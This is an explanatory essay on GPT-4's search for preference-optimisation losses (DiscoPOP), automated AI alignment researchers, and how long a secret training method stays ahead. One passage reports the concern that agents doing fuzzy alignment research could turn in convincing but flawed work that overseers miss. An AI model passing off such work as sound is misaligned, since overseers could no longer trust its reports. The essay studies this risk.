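In June 2024, a month after SimPO, Lu, Chan and colleagues used GPT-4 to automate the step of proposing a formula, in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. They gave it the code for DPO, SLiC, IPO and a paired version of KTO, with each method's MT-Bench score, and asked for its reasoning, a name and the code for a new loss. A program checked that the code ran, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with it, and sent the model's MT-Bench score back to GPT-4, which then proposed another loss.

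The group tested about 100 losses this way. Each run took half an hour on eight A100s, so the whole search used about 400 GPU-hours, or $800 at an assumed $2 an hour. They named their preferred result DiscoPOP. If z is DPO's margin, its loss is

$$f(z) = \big(1-\sigma(z/0.05)\big)\,\log\big(1+e^{-z}\big) + \sigma(z/0.05)\,e^{-z}$$

This blends DPO's logistic loss, which dominates when the pair is in the wrong order, with an exponential loss, which dominates when the order is right. Oddly, the first updates in training favour the *rejected* response. With β = 0.05, as in the search, the loss is 0.847 when the gap between the two log-ratios is zero, but it rises to 0.875 at a gap of 1 and falls to 0.808 at a gap of −1. Increasing the gap starts to lower the loss only once the gap passes about 1.5.

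A researcher working from theory would probably have rejected this formula, since Tang's general framework requires the opposite slope at zero. Lu and colleagues noticed the odd shape and suggested it might help by adding randomness. But when they trained a small model to write positive film reviews with β = 0.01, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, probably because the loss has a low point on the wrong side of zero.

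The table compares scores from the search with scores on a test that was never shown to GPT-4. Each AlpacaEval 2 score has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points.

| Loss | MT-Bench, used in the search | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu's group | 7.89 | 12.8% |
| DPO, released by Hugging Face | 7.81 | 14.7% |
| DBAQL, the highest score in the search | 7.98 | 11.4% |
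| AQFL | 7.93 | 15.6% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 14.8% |

The highest-scoring loss in the search did worse than every baseline on the new test. The search scores in the table are all within 0.2 points of each other, too close for MT-Bench to distinguish. DiscoPOP beat the group's own DPO model by 2 points but beat Hugging Face's DPO model by less than 0.1, and DPO did slightly better on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 could write losses about as good as DPO, much as human researchers had been doing, but the experiment is weak evidence that it found a better one.

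The set-up also limited what GPT-4 could find. The functions it wrote received four log-probabilities and no token counts, so it could not propose dividing by length, the change that mattered most in SimPO. The learning rate and β stayed fixed throughout, which favours losses that happen to suit those values.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searched a family of formulas with adjustable parameters instead of using a language model to generate code. It tuned the loss in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for robot control, then transferred it to language models. This avoids DiscoPOP's mistake of choosing a loss by its score on the final task.

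### AI agents as alignment researchers

By 2026, AI agents could run a whole research project of this kind. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and revise their approach. The agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem has a clear measure of progress, a score where 1 means matching a model trained on the correct labels. Anthropic reports that nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including model training. That is less than the estimate above for a full comparison of nine preference losses.

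*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) automated a more practical job. Its agent fine-tunes a model to remove a given safety failure, such as sycophancy or political bias, with little human help.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) compared AI agents with 28 experienced researchers. The agents proposed training methods and data for ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, and the researchers each had up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better. On deception, according to Anthropic, they closed 85% of the gap in safety, while the human methods closed 20%. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

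The comparison partly favoured the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the people had to submit theirs untested. Part of their lead therefore comes from repeated experiments. But the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the search and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had not simply fitted them to the test. The ability to repeat experiments easily is also a real advantage of automation, and a search for new preference losses needs it.

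All of these projects had a number to optimise, and research without one is harder to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that people struggle to supervise. Agents could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor their human colleagues notice, even without trying to deceive anyone. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but DiscoPOP's search is a small example of the risk, since its own score put one of the worst losses at the top.

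## What does this show about keeping training methods secret?

In 2024 a few people with a rented machine could invent and test a preference loss, and many did. This suggests that hiding one would have been pointless, because somebody else would soon have found it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Within months of DPO, many groups produced objectives that worked.
2. Each group needed few people and little money.
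3. If an inventor had hidden such an objective, another group would therefore soon have found it.
4. Keeping an objective of this kind secret therefore buys little time.

Leading developers act as though secrecy gives them an advantage. Anthropic published its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (February 2024). A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help protect "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. A preference loss is also a few lines of code, so the history of the DPO variants seems to weaken his argument.

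### Extending an open idea

The first two steps are correct if "little money" excludes the cost of the base model and the preference labels, which other people paid for. The third doesn't follow from them. The variants came after the DPO paper, which gave their inventors a derivation, a notation and evidence that the approach worked. They show how fast a field extends a published idea, but outsiders wouldn't have that starting point if the idea were kept secret.

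The count of variants also combines different kinds of work. Hiding a method does not stop another group from discovering it independently, and ULMA and KTO, which both learn from single labelled responses, come closest to independent discovery. R-DPO, which adds a length term to DPO, is follow-on work and could hardly have existed if DPO's inventors had kept their method secret. SimPO recombines known parts. Other groups can find a secret method this way if it combines public parts, but not if it depends on a part that nobody else has.

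RRHF and the direct version of SLiC-HF are better evidence of rediscovery. Both trained on preferences without a reward model, and both appeared in the weeks before DPO, so neither could have been based on it. If the Stanford group had kept DPO secret, other researchers would still have had substitutes that spring.

The preceding years suggest the opposite. Researchers had trained language models by RLHF with a KL penalty since 2019, and the formula for the optimal policy, from which DPO follows in two short steps, was already in print. Researchers could therefore have derived the loss about four years before anyone published it. It probably appeared when it did because more people were looking, since ChatGPT made RLHF famous in November 2022 and all three methods followed within about six months. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries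 in Science*, writes that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. The DPO paper drew many investigators to offline losses, so hiding it would also have left fewer people searching.

### What counts as the same discovery?

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently around the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Merton called such cases "multiples" and argued in 1961 that all discoveries are multiples in principle. In his view, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, only the discoveries made once need a special explanation.

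Merton's definition requires "similar" discoveries by scientists working independently, but researchers disagree about how similar they have to be. *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of mathematical models that were reinvented many times, counts a rediscovery only when people reach the same result in the same way. KTO and ULMA are different discoveries by that rule, because their inventors started from different ideas. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, use a much looser rule. They group papers that displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cite the new papers instead of the old one. Church's and Turing's reworkings of Gödel's incompleteness theorems form one such group.

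The looser rule can allow follow-on work, because every paper in a group builds on the same predecessor. Even so, few DPO variants would pass it, since papers that cite SimPO probably also cite DPO.

A company that keeps its loss function secret should use a rule between these. Its advantage ends when a rival has any loss function that works as well, however it was derived, so KTO and ULMA count as the same discovery if they perform alike. But the rival's loss function is evidence of rediscovery only if the rival found it without the company's help.

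Independence is hard to check from published papers. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 candidate papers and found only 34 whose authors acknowledged an independent counterpart. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers. A missing citation is also weak evidence of independence, because people can mistake a forgotten memory for a new idea. Merton describes this as cryptomnesia and gives the example of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who thought he had helped devise a way of numbering tables by page. Wallis later learned that a 1932 handbook had used it, and he was almost certain that the handbook was in his own office.

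A match between two discoveries is stronger evidence that they were independent when the match is detailed. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) discusses the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence so specific that its appearance in two distant cultures is striking evidence of independence. Averaging over tokens is a much more generic idea, which anyone concerned about response length might try, so its repeated appearance is weaker evidence that groups worked independently. However, generic ideas are also the ones that a secretive developer should most expect others to find.

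### How often does anyone rediscover an idea?

We can't answer this question from lists of discoveries that several people made independently, because the lists contain only successes. As Merton notes, we usually don't know how many other scientists worked on the same problem and failed. The economist Matt Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that we can't answer it from published ideas either, because the people most able to rediscover an idea hear about it and turn to something else.

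Clancy therefore looks at how often scientists are beaten to a result they are still working on. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where teams deposit finished protein models confidentially before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

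If a hidden idea has a 2.5% chance of being rediscovered each year, it has an even chance of staying hidden for 27 years. If the yearly chance is 75%, that time falls to six months.

Important problems attract many more people, however. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the rate of rediscovery rises in proportion, 2.5% a year becomes about 72%, and the idea has an even chance of being rediscovered within six and a half months. Preference training was a crowded field by early 2024, so the higher rate may be closer to the truth for a DPO variant. But biologists knew the popular proteins existed and were worth solving, whereas nobody outside a company would know its secret loss existed.

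Length normalisation gives a rough estimate of how long a developer could stay ahead by keeping a training method secret. DPO and RRHF's average over tokens were both public by the end of May 2023. Hugging Face's corrected IPO code combined averaging with log-ratios in early 2024, and Meng and colleagues published their test of length-normalised DPO that May. A developer who had privately combined DPO with averaging in June 2023 would have had a lead of roughly seven to eleven months. The value of that lead is uncertain, since the change does not help every model.

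Isolation can also send groups in different directions. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and Clancy describes a study in which the two sides' paper titles grew steadily less alike until the war ended. After the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. AI companies are far less isolated, because they read the same public papers and hire each other's staff.

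### Many variants, few clear improvements

A loss only has to train a model about as well as DPO does to count as having "worked" in the first step. Most of the roughly 60 named methods have not been independently tested on equal terms. Among the few that have, near-ties with DPO are common. This shows that losses about as good as DPO are easy to find, but not how much searching it would take to find one that is clearly better.

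Keeping a typical DPO variant secret would bring little advantage, however long the secret lasted, because the variant only matches DPO's performance.

The case for quick rediscovery is stronger when the secret is a better loss made from known parts, since two groups added the same constant to DPO within weeks of each other. A rival could also search all 140 combinations in the general formula without knowing that anyone had a secret. At the prices estimated earlier, one run of each combination would cost about $3,400 to $4,100, and 12 settings of each would cost less than $50,000.

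Identifying the best loss would take more work. If all 140 losses were equally good and each score had an error of 1.5 points, the top scorer would appear about 4 points better than it was by chance, so the rival would have to retest the top few. Such a search also misses anything that isn't built from the known parts, as GPT-4's search for losses missed length normalisation.

### What the formula leaves out

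After DPO was published, users needed months to find suitable data and settings. This suggests that a developer might have kept more of its lead by hiding only its data and settings than by hiding only its loss function. Even a leaked recipe would need new tuning for another model or task.

Other ideas may fit on one line and still be expensive to find. Training efficiency improved by an estimated factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a factor of 10 with small-scale tests of the main innovations. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the fact that many improvements bring larger gains at larger scale. A rival with a small budget could therefore test the right change, see little gain and discard it.

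Amodei's claim is therefore compatible with the history of the variants. A secret that costs little to copy can still cost $100 million to find if its value shows only in very large runs. Preference losses are a poor guide to such secrets, because researchers judged those losses by runs that cost $24.

### Protecting an idea of this size

The most direct study of the problem is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the research organisation RAND. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, and they include DPO among their examples of algorithmic insights. They define an insight's shelf life partly by how long another party takes to discover it independently. They write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks while others may do so for years, but they don't measure how common each case is.

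RAND concludes that small, simple insights are the hardest to secure, because one person can memorise them or give them away in conversation. Valuable insights don't seem to be naturally easier to protect, since the attention mechanism behind modern language models is also compact. RAND's main remedy is to divide knowledge among teams. In one of its examples, a researcher who needs to know how a training recipe depends on the data gets a summary instead of the recipe. That would do little to protect SimPO, because the summary "average over tokens, drop the reference model and add a margin" reveals almost the whole method. The strictest levels of protection involve isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel, which would be hard to justify for a lead of a few months.

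Outsiders can't easily tell from a model's answers which preference loss was used to train it, which makes the loss easier to keep secret. By contrast, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the idea of a reasoning model easy to notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the recipe, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for a comparable one four months later. This is one of the few cases that show how long it took to match a hidden method, but OpenAI's product had already shown that the idea worked, and its announcement had mentioned reinforcement learning.

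Competitors can also learn a secret without rediscovering it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that news of AI advances leaks quickly and that researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from very little information. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security for such insights is probably more neglected than security for model weights. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) attributed the speed of Chinese followers to both real innovation and copying from model outputs, and warned that US companies are vulnerable to hacking and insiders. Secrecy could therefore delay competitors only briefly even if nobody would have rediscovered the idea.

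Trade secret law gives training methods only limited protection in the United States. Information that is "readily ascertainable" doesn't qualify, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, and a rival who independently invents the same method may use it.

Companies seem to keep some technical lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that proprietary methods matter as much as shared ones in making small models efficient, though they matter less at the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* adds that followers could progress much more slowly if leading companies stopped their innovations from spreading, but would still catch up eventually as long as some shared progress continued. Both papers study a company's methods as a whole, so neither shows how long the lead from a single secret loss function would last.

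### Evidence that would decide the matter

Dated internal records could settle much of this. A developer that has used an unpublished preference objective can compare the date its staff first ran it with the date outsiders first published an equivalent. Across many objectives, these gaps would measure how long secrecy lasts. The sample would have to include objectives that nobody has matched yet, because leaving them out would make rediscovery look faster than it is. The records would also have to show that each objective beat a well-tuned DPO, and that the outsiders who matched it had not heard about it.

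Structural biologists have records of this kind because of their confidential deposits. AI developers have no shared equivalent, though any of them could publish a cryptographic hash of a training method's description. This short code would later prove when the description existed, without revealing it in the meantime.

Researchers could run another test without a company's cooperation. They could take a language model whose training data ends before DPO was published in May 2023, give it the RLHF objective and the Bradley–Terry model, and ask for a simpler way to train on preference pairs. If it often produced DPO's loss, that would suggest the idea was easy to reach. Failure would mean little, because models from that period were weak at mathematics. The prompt would have to avoid asking for a method without a reward model, since that would reveal much of the idea.
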